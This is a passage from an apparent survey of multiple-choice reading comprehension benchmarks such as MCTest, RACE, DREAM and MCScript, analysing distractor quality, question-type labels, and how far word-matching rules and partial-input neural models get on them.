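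Zyrianova and colleagues treated an odd option out as one kind of error and excluded questions that had one from further analysis. If three options are places and the fourth is a reason, for example, a student may be able to guess the answer without reading the text. The researchers accepted questions whose options were of two kinds in equal numbers, or of four different kinds, since no single option stands out.

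*Generating Distractors for Reading Comprehension Questions from Real Examinations* (2018), which describes a program trained on RACE to write distractors, reports another fault in the dataset. Some of the teachers' distractors were unrelated to the article, so a student could easily exclude them. The researchers removed these by counting how often a distractor's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs occurred in the article. This filter is rough, because a tempting distractor can use entirely different words from the article.

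Raina, Liusie and Gales (*Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, 2023) tried to measure distractor quality automatically. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, on RACE and a similar set of college-level questions. They measured plausibility as the total probability the model assigned to the three distractors. The average was 11.8% for RACE-M and 15.7% for RACE-H, compared with 27.7% for a set of Cambridge reading questions.

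These plausibility figures add little to what the model's accuracy already shows, so they are not strong evidence that RACE has weak distractors. The model's accuracy was 88.1% on RACE-M, 84.4% on RACE-H and 74.3% on the Cambridge questions. In each case accuracy and plausibility add up to about 100%, as expected from any model that is about as confident as it is accurate. The model had also trained on RACE but not on the Cambridge questions.

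Their measure of diversity is more informative. A second model scored how much a question's distractors differed in meaning, with 100 meaning completely different. If two distractors mean the same thing, a reader can reject both, because only one option can be right. RACE-M averaged 66.8 and RACE-H 75.7, so the distractors for younger students were more alike.

#### DREAM's discarded options and confusing distractors

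Sun and colleagues cut the exam questions to three options by removing wrong options at random, regardless of how tempting they were. If a four-option question had one wrong option that was much more tempting than the others, that option had a one in three chance of being removed.

Many good distractors remained, however. Sun and colleagues scored how closely each option matched the wording of the dialogue. In 54.5% of the development questions, at least one distractor matched better than the correct answer. The figure was 73.0% among the questions that all three of their own systems answered wrongly.

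The DREAM paper describes two main kinds of confusing distractor. One kind attaches a detail from the dialogue to the wrong person. In one dialogue, a man tells a woman about a trip with his wife to see his parents-in-law. The question is how the two speakers are related. They are friends, but the distractors are "Husband and wife" and "Parent-in-law and son-in-law", which are both relationships that come up in the conversation.

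Other distractors are true but do not answer the question. In one passage, a boy called Tom refuses to clean his shoes because they will only get dirty again. When he asks for food, his mother replies that he would only be hungry again tomorrow. The question is why she says she won't feed him. One distractor is that he had lunch at school, which she mentions, but her real reason is to correct his bad habit.

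How closely an option matches the dialogue is still a useful clue to the answer, even though a distractor matches best in 54.5% of questions. If matching had nothing to do with being correct, each of the three options would be equally likely to match best, and a distractor would do so in about 67% of questions. A program that always chose the best match would get up to 45.5% of questions right, compared with 33.3% by chance.

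The rise to 73.0% is good evidence about why these three systems failed, but weaker evidence that the same distractors would mislead a different kind of system. Two of the three used sliding-window scores, one in a fixed rule and the other as input to a set of decision trees. Such systems tend to fail when a distractor matches well, so the questions that all three missed were bound to include many such distractors.

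### Always choosing the longest option

Length can also make distractors easy to spot. Si and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the passage and the question and always picks the longest option. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score this rule covers.

| Dataset | Chance level | Longest option | Share of the way to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 25.0% | 34.6% | 13% |
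| MC500 | 25.0% | 35.0% | 13% |
| RACE-M | 25.0% | 29.1% | 5% |
| RACE-H | 25.0% | 29.2% | 6% |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 34.3% | 1% |
| MCScript | 50.0% | 55.0% | 10% |
| MCScript2.0 (development portion) | 50.0% | 58.7% | 17% |

The rule works best where crowd workers wrote the options. A likely reason is that correct answers need more detail than wrong ones. Exam writers may know about this problem, since they are normally required to make options equal in length. DREAM's result is so close to chance that it could be due to random variation in the sample.

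MC500's rule about words from the story made no difference here, as expected, because it does not concern length. The result for MCScript2.0 is more surprising, because the classifier used for adversarial filtering took length into account. But the filtering could only choose from wrong answers that workers had written, so if most of those were short, it could not add longer ones. Annotators also replaced nearly 3,000 wrong answers by hand after the filtering.

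The change in how Ostermann and colleagues chose the correct answers may also have contributed. A short answer has fewer words that can overlap with a story, so the old low-overlap rule probably favoured short correct answers. Without that rule, longer ones had a better chance of being chosen.

### STARC: a fixed role for every distractor

The distractors in all four tests were controlled loosely, if at all. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) proposes a stricter design, in which every option has a set relation to the passage. For each question, the writer marks a critical span, which is the part of the passage a reader must understand to answer it, and a distractor span, which is another part that supplies material for one of the wrong options.

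The example is a paragraph about Bolivia, which had argued that the 1961 convention governing international drugs policy conflicted with its new constitution. Bolivia obtained an exemption that lets its indigenous people chew coca leaves. The question asks for the purpose of the convention.

| Option | Relation to the passage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, but usually not in the passage's own words | Regulating international policy on drugs |
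| B | A plausible misunderstanding of the critical span | Discussing whether indigenous people in Bolivia should be allowed to chew coca leaves |
| C | Refers to the distractor span, but does not answer the question | Discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution |
| D | Plausible in general, but without support in the passage | Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers |

A reader who chooses B has found the right part of the text but misunderstood it. One who chooses C has understood some of the paragraph, while one who chooses D has shown no sign of understanding any of it. Ordinary distractors don't distinguish between these kinds of error.

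STARC also has rules to prevent readers from guessing the answer from the form of the options. Ideally, the four options are either all phrased alike or all phrased differently. If one stands out, it should be the correct answer no more often than any of the others. Writers should avoid making B the opposite of A and should keep the options similar in length.

Berzak and colleagues used this design for OneStopQA, a dataset based on 30 *Guardian* articles, each in three versions of different difficulty. They wrote three questions for each of the 162 paragraphs, 486 in total, and every question works with all three versions. Correct answers average 7.2 words and the three kinds of distractor average between 6.9 and 8.1, so length is little help in identifying the correct answer.

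The researchers also tried out the questions on 96 people per article. Each person first guessed the answer, then read the paragraph, and then answered again without looking back at it. The researchers reconsidered any question that more than 60% had guessed correctly, and any that fewer than 50% or more than 95% got right after reading. They checked every distractor that more than 30% chose after reading. None of the four older tests had a trial in which people guessed before seeing the passage.

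The distractors worked largely as intended. In a later experiment, crowd workers who could see the paragraph chose B 10.3% of the time, C 6.8% and D 2.2%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on RACE and then on OneStopQA, chose the wrong options in the same order of frequency, at 8.9%, 3.0% and 2.1%. When Berzak and colleagues trained and tested it on the critical span alone, it chose C only 0.6% of the time, because the text that C was based on was missing. When they removed only the critical span, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 41.1%.

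In the Bolivian example, B repeats "indigenous people", "chew" and "leaves" from the paragraph, so a program could choose B by matching words, without misunderstanding the passage in the way the writer had in mind.

The true but irrelevant distractors in DREAM are much like STARC's option C, so exam writers sometimes produce such options without a scheme. STARC includes one in every question, labels it, and marks its place in the text. This takes a great deal of manual work, and OneStopQA's 486 questions are far too few to train a large model from scratch. Berzak and colleagues intended OneStopQA mainly for testing, and gave it the same four-option format as RACE so that models could train on RACE first.

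## What the question-type labels show

Most of the evidence that the four tests require inference comes from people who labelled the questions by the kind of thinking each one needs. For MCTest, the person who wrote a question also labelled it. MCScript used five crowd workers per question, RACE used two, and DREAM used two annotators. Only MCTest and MCScript have labels for every question, so the percentages for RACE and DREAM are estimates from samples.

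### RACE's five classes

Lai and colleagues adapted their classes from two studies of questions about news. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) labelled 100 questions from a large, automatically generated dataset of CNN stories. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reworked the categories for questions that crowd workers wrote about CNN articles. The examples in the table come from *NewsQA* because Lai and colleagues gave none. The last three columns show the percentage of questions in each class.

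| Class | Meaning | Example | RACE-M | RACE-H | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | The question exactly matches a stretch of the passage | When were the findings published? The article says the "findings were published Thursday" | 29.4 | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| Paraphrasing | Exactly one sentence restates or implies the question, and it contains the answer | Who is the struggle between in Rwanda? The struggle "pits" Tutsis against Hutu | 14.8 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
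| Single-sentence reasoning | The reader infers the answer from one sentence with incomplete information or a related idea | Who drew inspiration from presidents? Rudy Ruiz says presidents' lives can make them role models | 31.3 | 34.1 | 33.4 |
| Multi-sentence reasoning | The reader combines information from several sentences | Where is Brittanee Drexel from? One sentence mentions the mother of a student from Rochester, and another shows that the student is Drexel | 22.6 | 26.9 | 25.8 |
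| Ambiguous or insufficient | The passage gives no answer, or more than one | Whose mother is moving to the White House? The article mentions Barack Obama's mother-in-law but never Michelle Obama | 1.8 | 7.1 | 5.8 |

The two reasoning classes add up to 59.2%, the main figure behind the claim that RACE tests reasoning. Lai and colleagues based it on 50 middle school and 50 high school passages with five questions each. Two crowd workers answered and labelled each of the 500 questions. The totals for RACE are consistent with weighting high school questions three to one over middle school questions, which is close to the actual ratio in the dataset.

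Lai and colleagues did not report how often the two workers gave a question the same label. The workers also got about 30% of the high school questions wrong, and a worker who misunderstood a question may have labeled the reasoning that led to the wrong answer.

The RACE paper compares its 59.2% share of reasoning questions with 33.9% for NewsQA, 20.5% for SQuAD and 21% for the CNN questions. But crowd workers labelled the RACE questions, while Trischler and colleagues labelled NewsQA and SQuAD themselves. Trischler and colleagues also chose the harder class when a question fitted two, a rule the RACE paper doesn't state. The classes differ slightly too. For example, the CNN figure includes 19 questions that Chen and colleagues had labelled "partial clues", which the RACE paper counts as single-sentence reasoning.

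RACE probably contains more reasoning questions than the other three, since Sun and colleagues found that only 13% of its correct answers are stretches of text from the passage. The size of the difference is much less certain.

Lai and colleagues also described five common kinds of reasoning question, without giving their shares. A question can belong to more than one kind:

- Detail reasoning: the answer is in the passage, but matching the question's words does not find it. A question about the first postage stamp asks where it was made, and the reader has to gather from the setting of the story that it was England.
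- Whole-picture reasoning: the reader has to understand the entire story. In the same passage, a girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying that she can't afford the postage. Only later does she explain that signs on the envelope had already told her the news. The question is why she handed it back.
- Summarization: the reader chooses the best summary or title.
- Attitude analysis: the reader works out what the author or a character thinks. One passage says that many people "optimistically thought" industry awards would lead to quieter appliances, and the question asks for the author's own attitude.
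- World knowledge: the reader needs outside knowledge, most often simple arithmetic, as in the question about the park's opening hours.

### DREAM's overlapping categories

For DREAM, two annotators labelled about 1,020 questions, a random quarter of the development and test sets. Sun and colleagues merged word matching and paraphrasing into one category, called matching. In their example, the question is what kind of room a man wants to rent, and he says he is interested in renting a two-bedroom apartment. All other questions count as reasoning, which they divided into four subcategories.

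| Category | What the reader needs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | One sentence that contains the answer | 11.7% |
| Reasoning: summary | The whole dialogue, for example to identify its topic | 12.1% |
| Reasoning: logic | Several sentences, but not the whole dialogue | 72.5% |
| Reasoning: arithmetic | A calculation | 4.4% |
| Reasoning: commonsense | Knowledge that the dialogue does not supply | 33.7% |

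The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several reasoning labels. In one dialogue, a woman says tomorrow is Christmas Day and a man says his birthday is in two days. To work out when his birthday is, the reader must combine the two remarks (logic), know that Christmas Day is 25 December (commonsense), and calculate 25 − 1 + 2 = 26 (arithmetic).

Sun and colleagues defined the logic category broadly to make labelling less ambiguous. It includes every question that needs several sentences to answer, except summary questions. A question that only requires linking "he" in one turn to a name in the previous turn would count as logic. Together, the logic and summary categories make up the 84.6% of DREAM questions that require several sentences, which is the dataset's best-known figure.

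DREAM's figure is more than three times RACE's 25.8% for multi-sentence reasoning. Part of the difference may be real, because speakers in a dialogue spread information over short turns. But the higher figure doesn't mean DREAM's questions need more elaborate reasoning.

Sun and colleagues did measure agreement, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The correction matters when one label is very common. Two people who each labeled a random 88% of questions "reasoning" would still agree on 79% of all questions.

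Kappa between the annotators was 0.67 on the development questions and 0.68 on the test questions, about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is reasonable for a judgement of this kind, but there is no separate figure for each category.

The distinction between summary and logic questions may be less reliable than the others. Summary questions make up 8.4% of the development sample and 15.9% of the test sample, although Sun and colleagues divided the dialogues at random. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between samples of about 510 questions. The share of questions that need several sentences to answer differs less, at 82.9% and 86.3%.

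### Labels for every question in MCScript and MCTest

The workers labeled MCScript's questions as text-based or script-based by majority vote, and a vote of three to two counted as much as a unanimous one. By these labels, 27.4% of the questions are script-based, and Ostermann and colleagues also checked this share by hand on a random sample.

Some questions fit both categories. One asks what time of day breakfast is eaten. The story never mentions the morning, but it contains phrases such as "I woke up", so a reader can answer from either the text or general knowledge.

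The workers chose a category before writing answers, so the label can't reflect the options. For the question of how long a shower took, the final options are a few hours and a few minutes. Choosing between these is much easier than estimating the time without options.

MCTest's writers labeled each of their questions by whether answering it required one sentence of the story or several. About 55% of the 2,640 questions are labeled "multiple", slightly more than the required half. This share follows from the accuracy that Richardson and colleagues reported for a program on each group and on both together.

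Two later studies checked these labels and got very different results. In the first, *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension* (2017), Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa had two annotators mark which of ten skills each of 320 MCTest questions needs. One skill is coreference resolution, such as working out whom "she" refers to. The new labels conflicted with the writers' labels on only 11 questions, or 3.4%.

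However, the check only covered questions that the writer had marked "multiple". Such a question counted as a conflict if the annotators found no skill that linked sentences. A question marked "one" could not count as a conflict, however many sentences it needed.

The second study, *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Kido and colleagues, 2017), asked annotators to select the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. The average for 100 MCTest questions was 1.18 sentences, which means that at most 18% of them needed two or more. If 55% had, the average would have been at least 1.55.

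The annotators saw the correct answer, so they may have selected only the sentence that confirms it, while the writers may have included sentences needed to follow the story. Either way, the share of MCTest questions that need several sentences depends heavily on who labels the questions and how.

### Whether the labels predict difficulty

If the labels reflect what makes questions hard for programs, programs should do worse on questions with the harder labels. Richardson and colleagues tested this using their sliding-window algorithm with its distance penalty.

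| Portion of MCTest | Questions marked "one" / "multiple" | Accuracy on "one" | Accuracy on "multiple" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 test | 112 / 128 | 75.9% | 57.8% | 18.1 |
| MC160 training and development | 185 / 215 | 68.1% | 67.4% | 0.7 |
| MC500 test | 272 / 328 | 57.4% | 56.1% | 1.3 |
| MC500 training and development | 633 / 767 | 61.8% | 55.3% | 6.5 |

Over all 2,640 questions, the program scores 63.1% on those marked "one" and 57.5% on those marked "multiple", so the label predicts difficulty only slightly, even for a program that matches words. The gap is large in the MC160 test set but almost disappears in the rest of MC160 and in the MC500 test set. The sentences needed for a "multiple" question can be next to each other, where a single window can cover both, which may partly explain why the overall gap is small.

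The number of skills a question needs seems to be a better predictor of the score. On Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa's 320 questions, the same program scored 57.6% when a question needed no skill, 47.4% when it needed three and 33.3% when it needed five, though the last figure comes from only three questions. The stronger word-matching program by Smith and colleagues scored between 66% and 68% on questions that needed one to three skills and 52% on those that needed four.

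Lai and colleagues charted RACE scores by question type but didn't give exact figures. The sliding-window method did better on word-matching questions than on those that needed paraphrasing or reasoning. Crowd workers also did best on word matching and worst on reasoning.

The workers' scores are weaker evidence than they look because the same people answered and labelled the questions. A worker who finds a question easy is likely to both label it word matching and answer it correctly.

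The Stanford Attentive Reader, a neural model, did no better on word-matching questions than on reasoning ones. Lai and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that the model had been trained on fewer word-matching questions, or that the options in such questions were too similar for it to tell apart. The model may also have often chosen an answer without finding the relevant part of the passage. If so, the kind of reasoning needed to get from that part to the answer would have had little effect on its accuracy. Unreliable labels could also hide a real difference, but the sliding window's results suggest that the labels are not just noise.

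Sun and colleagues found the same contrast between two kinds of system on DREAM. Their decision trees, which used word-matching scores among other clues, reached 68.1% on matching questions and 49.4% on reasoning questions. Their fine-tuned language model scored about the same on both (57.0% and 56.8%). It scored highest on summary questions (73.6%), although these supposedly require the whole dialogue. Both systems scored below chance on arithmetic, but the sample contained only about 26 such questions.

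On MCScript, the neural reader even did somewhat better on script-based questions than on text-based ones. Across the four tests, then, the labels are a better guide to how hard a question is for word-matching systems than for neural ones.

### A second set of labels for three of the tests

*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara et al., 2018) applied the same scheme to questions from 12 datasets, including MCTest, RACE and MCScript. It first divided each dataset into easy and hard questions. A question counted as easy if a neural reader answered it correctly when given the passage, the options and only the first two words of the question. It also counted as easy if the correct answer appeared in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. All other questions were hard.

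The researchers then labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset themselves, without knowing which were which. They saw the options and the correct answer, and recorded the minimum skills needed to choose that answer over the other options. Each valid question received one of the first five labels in the table, and the last row is a separate judgement.

| Label (% of valid questions) | MCTest easy | MCTest hard | RACE easy | RACE hard | MCScript easy | MCScript hard |
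|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 56.7 | 46.7 | 17.2 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 46.7 |
| Paraphrasing | 6.7 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Commonsense or world knowledge | 30.0 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 36.7 |
| The text as a whole, or its author | 3.3 | 3.3 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics or logic | 3.3 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Several sentences or clauses | 46.7 | 73.3 | 58.6 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

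If the easy and hard samples are weighted by their real shares of each dataset, word matching is enough for about 50% of MCTest questions, 39% of MCScript questions and 11% of RACE questions. By this measure RACE is the most demanding of the three, and its 11% is close to the 15.8% that Lai and colleagues found in independent labelling. About a quarter of MCScript's questions need outside knowledge, close to the 27.4% that a separate group of labellers classed as script-based.

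The two sets of labels differ on how many sentences a question needs. With the same weighting, about 69% of RACE questions need more than one sentence in the labels by Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, compared with 25.8% in the original labels. The main reason is probably that Sugawara, Inui and colleagues counted a subordinate clause as a separate sentence.

Each column covers 30 questions, so one question is 3.3 percentage points. The ten-point gap in word matching between easy and hard MCTest questions is therefore three questions, and could easily be chance. The clearest difference is in the last row for MCScript, where nine of the hard questions and none of the easy ones needed several sentences or clauses.

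The researchers also checked whether the questions were valid, meaning that the passage gives an answer and only one answer is right. They accepted all 60 questions from MCTest and all 60 from MCScript, and rejected one from RACE as ambiguous. The correct answers were already marked, which makes it harder to notice that a second option is defensible, so this check may have missed some faulty questions.

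Finally, they compared the labels with their systems' scores across all 12 datasets. On the tests without answer options, the neural reader did better on word-matching questions (a correlation of 0.27) and worse on those that needed knowledge (−0.29). They used a different neural reader on the multiple-choice tests and found no such pattern. *NewsQA* reports a similar pattern for a neural model that had to find the answer in the article itself. The model did worse on questions that required inference or combining sentences.

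One explanation is that answer options give a program other ways to reach the answer, so the difficulty of the intended method matters less. But the systems and texts differed too, so we can't tell from these studies whether the options are the cause.

### How a person answers and what a question requires

Each RACE label records the thinking involved in one way the labeller found to reach the answer. Other ways may not need reasoning, so the labels don't support Zhang and colleagues' strong claim that reasoning is "indispensable" for answering most of the questions correctly.

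In RACE's example story about Alice, the tempting wrong answer is that she had no money to pay the postage, which is almost exactly what she says to the mailman. The correct answer, that she already knew what was in the letter, shares much less wording with the story, so a program that matches words will probably choose the wrong one.

The other example is a summarization question that asks for the best title for a passage with advice on eating during the holidays. The answer is "How to avoid weight gain over holidays". The words "avoid", "weight", "gain" and "holidays" all occur in the passage, while each of the other titles contains at least one important word that doesn't, such as "feasting", "slim" or "boring". A program can pick the right title by counting how many of its words occur in the passage, without summarizing anything. Lai and colleagues class both questions as reasoning, but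 this method fails only on the one about Alice.

Instructions to labellers can narrow the gap between the two meanings. Sugawara, Kido and colleagues showed their annotators the answer and asked them to simulate the process of reaching it. They acknowledged that the resulting labels did not measure the ability to search a passage for the right sentences. Asking for the minimum skills, as the 2018 study did, comes closer to identifying what a question requires. But labellers still have to think of the easiest method, and fluent readers may never consider counting words.

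*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) acknowledges that it is difficult to determine whether a question requires a given type of reasoning. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) calls the definitions of such skills "often subjective and changeable". Programs that can only match words, or that receive only part of the input, provide a more direct test. If they consistently score well above chance on a group of questions, many of those questions do not require the reasoning that their labels describe.

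## How far word matching goes

The best-known word-matching rule is the sliding window that Richardson and colleagues wrote for MCTest, which other researchers later ran on RACE and DREAM.

### The window score and the distance penalty

The sliding window gives each option the score of its best window. If S is the set of distinct words in the question and the option, and |S| is their number, the window score in the notation of Sun and colleagues, who restated the formulas for DREAM, is

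sw = maxⱼ Σₖ weight(Pⱼ₊ₖ), for k = 1 to |S|

Pⱼ₊ₖ is the passage word at position j + k. A word in S has weight log(1 + 1/C), where C is its count in the passage, and any other word has weight zero.

The distance penalty measures how close the option's words come to the question's words. The method first drops stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "he", and any option words that are also in the question. Then

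d = δ / (|P| − 1)  and  score = sw − d

Here |P| is the length of the passage and δ is the smallest number of words between a question word and an option word, plus one. If the question or the option has no words left that occur in the passage, d is 1, its maximum.

Window scores often exceed 2, and the penalty is usually below 0.2 when the option's words occur in the passage. So the penalty matters mainly when options have similar window scores or when an option's words are absent from the passage.

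### Four questions about James the Turtle

The story of James the Turtle, which Richardson and colleagues picked at random from MC500's training portion, is 166 words long. The scores below use natural logarithms and treat "off" and "up" as stop words. A word that occurs once in the story has a weight of 0.69, while "James", which occurs four times, has a weight of 0.22, and "the", which occurs eight times, has a weight of 0.12.

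One question asks what James pulled off the shelves in the grocery store. Adding the answer "pudding" to the question's words gives S 12 words. The best window is "the grocery store and pulled all the pudding off the shelves and". It scores 3.82, from five words with a weight of 0.69 each ("grocery", "store", "pudding", "off" and "shelves") and three counts of "the". "Pulled" adds nothing because the question has "pull". The distractors score best on the same part of the story, but they don't get the 0.69 for "pudding".

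| Option | Window score | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **pudding** (correct) | 3.82 | 0.02 | 3.80 |
| fries | 3.13 | 0.11 | 3.02 |
| food | 3.13 | 0.07 | 3.06 |
| splinters | 3.13 | 1.00 | 2.13 |

"Splinters" gets the full penalty because the story only has the singular.

The method fails on the question "What did James do after he ordered the fries?"

| Option | Window score | Penalty | Score |
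|---|---|---|---|
| went to the grocery store | 2.75 | 0.11 | 2.64 |
| **went home without paying** (correct) | 2.21 | 0.04 | 2.17 |
| ate them | 1.64 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| made up his mind to be a better turtle | 5.01 | 0.01 | 5.00 |

The winning distractor copies the end of the story word for word, and 11 of the story's last 18 words are in its set. The correct answer paraphrases the story, which has "didn't pay" and "headed home", so only "home" matches near the fries. Treating "pay" and "paying" as the same word would raise the correct answer's score to 2.89, still far below the distractor's. The distractor also benefits from its length, which gives it a window of 18 words instead of 13, but it would win even if each score were divided by window length.

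All four options score 1.06 on the question about the turtle's name. Their best window is around the phrase "what kind of trouble", which is unrelated to the name. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of "James" because "James" directly follows "trouble" near the end of the story.

The penalty can also favor a wrong answer. When the question is where James went after the grocery store, "his room" outscores "a fast food restaurant" by 2.73 to 2.66, because "James" happens to occur three words after "room". The method therefore gets two of the four questions right.

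#### A correction to the published formula

The dataset's results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, points out a mistake in the paper's penalty. The penalty should use the average distance from each question word to its nearest option word, but the paper takes only the smallest distance. The page also multiplies the penalty by 10 for MC160 and by 11 for MC500, weights that worked well on the development portions.

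With these changes, the restaurant wins by 1.24 to 0.16, because one chance neighbour no longer decides the result. The method still answers the questions about the shelves and the turtle's name correctly. On the fries question, the correct answer rises to second place with 1.55, but the copied sentence still wins with 3.37.

The page also replaces random tie-breaking with partial credit, so a correct answer in a three-way tie earns a third of a point. Under the revised procedure, the method scores 68.0% on MC160 and 59.9% on MC500, compared with 66.3% and 56.7% in the paper.

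### Scores on MCTest, RACE and DREAM

Lai and colleagues ran only the window part on RACE, so the comparison across tests should use the window column. The next column shows the window's gain over chance as a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

| Test portion | Chance level | Window only | Share of the way to 100% | Window minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 25.0% | 55.8% | 41% | 66.3% |
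| MC500 | 25.0% | 51.5% | 35% | 56.7% |
| RACE-M | 25.0% | 37.3% | 16% | not reported |
| RACE-H | 25.0% | 30.4% | 7% | not reported |
| RACE, all | 25.0% | 32.2% | 10% | not reported |
| DREAM | 33.3% | 42.5% | 14% | 44.6% |

MCScript is missing from this comparison because Ostermann and colleagues used the name "sliding window" for a different method, which compares averaged word vectors. They also counted overlapping words, but the score from that method depends heavily on how they chose the answers.

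Word matching gets 51.5% of questions right on MCTest but only 37.3% on the exam questions in RACE-M. Lai and colleagues concluded from this gap that RACE needs more reasoning. That may be true, but these scores can't establish it. They measure how often the correct answer shares more nearby words with the passage than the distractors do, and a low score can have other causes.

One such cause is vocabulary. Sun and colleagues extended the method to match related words as well. They took a vector for each word from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, and added a bonus for options whose average vector was close to that of a stretch of the dialogue. They also gave extra weight to the turns of the speaker mentioned in the question. Together, these changes raised the score on DREAM from 44.6% to 50.1%. On the development portion, removing the vectors lowered the score by 4.7 points and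 removing the speaker information lowered it by 1.4. The extended rule still involves no inference from the dialogue, so part of the original rule's failure on DREAM came from different wording.

Distractors are another cause. The rule gets the fries question wrong, but a child can answer it from two neighbouring sentences. Replacing the copied distractor would make the question easier to answer by word matching without changing what a reader has to understand. Passage length may matter too, because a longer passage has more places where a distractor can match by accident, and RACE's passages are by far the longest.

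Lai and colleagues chose the window size that worked best on RACE's training and development sets, whereas MCTest's rule bases it on the number of words in the question and option.

Which test is harder can depend on the system. The Stanford Attentive Reader covers 24% of the way from chance to 100% on RACE and 10% on DREAM, so DREAM is harder for it, while RACE is slightly harder for the sliding window. RACE has 14 times as many training questions as DREAM, which probably explains much of this difference, so neither order shows which test requires more reasoning.

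### A stronger word matcher

The sliding window is a crude matcher, so its score understates what word matching can achieve. Smith and colleagues built a better one for MCTest. It goes through the story 29 times, once for each window size from 2 to 30 words, and adds up the scores. It then adds the number of matches in the whole story and combines the result with the distance score. An option can therefore earn points from several parts of the story, whereas the original rule counts only the best stretch.

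They also added some simple language processing:

- **Stemming** removes word endings, so that "paying" matches "pay".
- **Coreference resolution** lets the program replace words like "he" with the character's name, score the story again and add the two scores. This helped with "who", "which" and "where" questions but not with "why" questions, so they applied it selectively.
- **A negation rule** reverses the word scores for questions such as "What did James not eat for dinner?", where an option that is missing from the story is often correct.

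Smith and colleagues also tried rules for questions about time. For a question about what Jane did before she went home, the program looked for the sentence in which she goes home and gave less weight to everything after it. The gain was negligible, so they left these rules out.

The table compares the result with the revised sliding window. Its last two columns add the output of BIUTEE, a program that estimates whether a statement follows from a text. To use it, Richardson and colleagues had combined each question with each of its options to form a statement, for example that James pulled pudding off the shelves.

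| MCTest test portion | Sliding window with distance | Smith and colleagues | Sliding window plus BIUTEE | Smith and colleagues plus BIUTEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 68.0% | 72.2% | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| MC500 | 59.9% | 62.7% | 63.3% | 66.0% |

On its own, BIUTEE scored only 57.9% and 55.0%, below the sliding window with distance, although its designers built it to recognise inferences. MCTest has so few training questions that systems that learned from them did not do much better than hand-written word-matching rules either. The best result on the dataset's results page, from 2016, is 71.0% on MC500, and the best on MC160 is 75.3%. One neural network on the same page scored 52.9% on MC500, less than the sliding window without the penalty.

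The stronger matcher still does poorly on some types of question. On MC500, even with BIUTEE, it answered 34% of the 29 negation questions and 48% of the 43 number questions correctly. Some of the number questions require counting characters, and one requires finding the probability of an event. It scored 58% on questions about the story as a whole, such as where it is set. It scored 81% on "why" questions, but less without BIUTEE.

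#### Why MC500 is harder than MC160

All of these methods do worse on MC500 than on MC160. The improvements by Smith and colleagues also helped less on MC500, where together they added 2.4 points on the training and development questions, compared with 6.3 on MC160. People do about equally well on both sets, and raters found the stories similarly clear, so Smith and colleagues argued that the difference comes from how the workers wrote the questions and answers. They pointed to MC500's rule about words from the story.

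The effect of the distance penalty supports this explanation. An option whose words don't appear in the story gets the full penalty, and MC500's rule leaves fewer such distractors, so the penalty should help less there. It raised the test score by 10.4 points on MC160 and 5.2 on MC500. The gains on the training and development questions were closer, at 8.3 and 6.0 points.

However, other changes between the two collections could also have affected the questions, namely the grammar test, the random nouns and the lack of a sample story. Richardson and colleagues developed their method on MC160 without looking at MC500, which might have favoured MC160. That choice can't explain the whole difference, since Smith and colleagues developed their method on both collections. Separating the rule's effect from that of the other changes would require stories collected with and without the rule under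 otherwise the same conditions.

### Two words of the question, one sentence of the passage

A neural model may also rely on crude cues, but we can't find them by simply reading its rules. Sugawara and colleagues looked for such cues in a 2018 study of 12 datasets by giving models only part of the input. For the multiple-choice tests, they used the Gated-Attention Reader, a neural model that processes the passage repeatedly, using the question each time.

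In one experiment, they gave the reader the passage and options but only the first one, two or four words of the question. With two words, "What did James pull off of the shelves in the grocery store?" becomes "What did". In the other experiment, they removed word endings and stop words, found the sentence that shared the most words with the question, and checked whether it contained the correct answer. Because many correct options are not copied from the passage, they treated the stretch of text most similar to the correct option as the answer.

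| | MCTest | RACE | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the full question | 34.3% | 42.7% | 75.5% |
| Score with the first four words | 36.1% | 38.4% | 73.7% |
| Score with the first two words | 33.9% | 37.7% | 71.1% |
| Score with the first word | 34.9% | 36.4% | 70.9% |
| Retained share with the first two words | 96% | 72% | 83% |
| Questions with the answer in the most similar sentence | 33.5% | 23.2% | 17.7% |
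| Score on those questions, whole passage | 33.1% | 40.8% | 74.0% |
| Score on those questions, that sentence only | 32.4% | 40.4% | 74.4% |
| Score on the other questions, whole passage | 34.9% | 43.3% | 75.8% |

On RACE and MCScript, the model keeps most of its above-chance accuracy without the words that show what the question is about. Sugawara and colleagues suggested that the correct option's words occur more often in the passage than the wrong options' words, which would let the model choose without the rest of the question.

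They read the MCTest result differently, as a sign that the questions were so difficult that seeing the whole question didn't help. A simpler explanation is that the reader had learned very little from MCTest's small training portion. Its 34.3% is far below the sliding window's score. A model that barely beats chance has little room to fall when most of the question is removed, so the 96% reflects the weakness of this reader more than the nature of MCTest.

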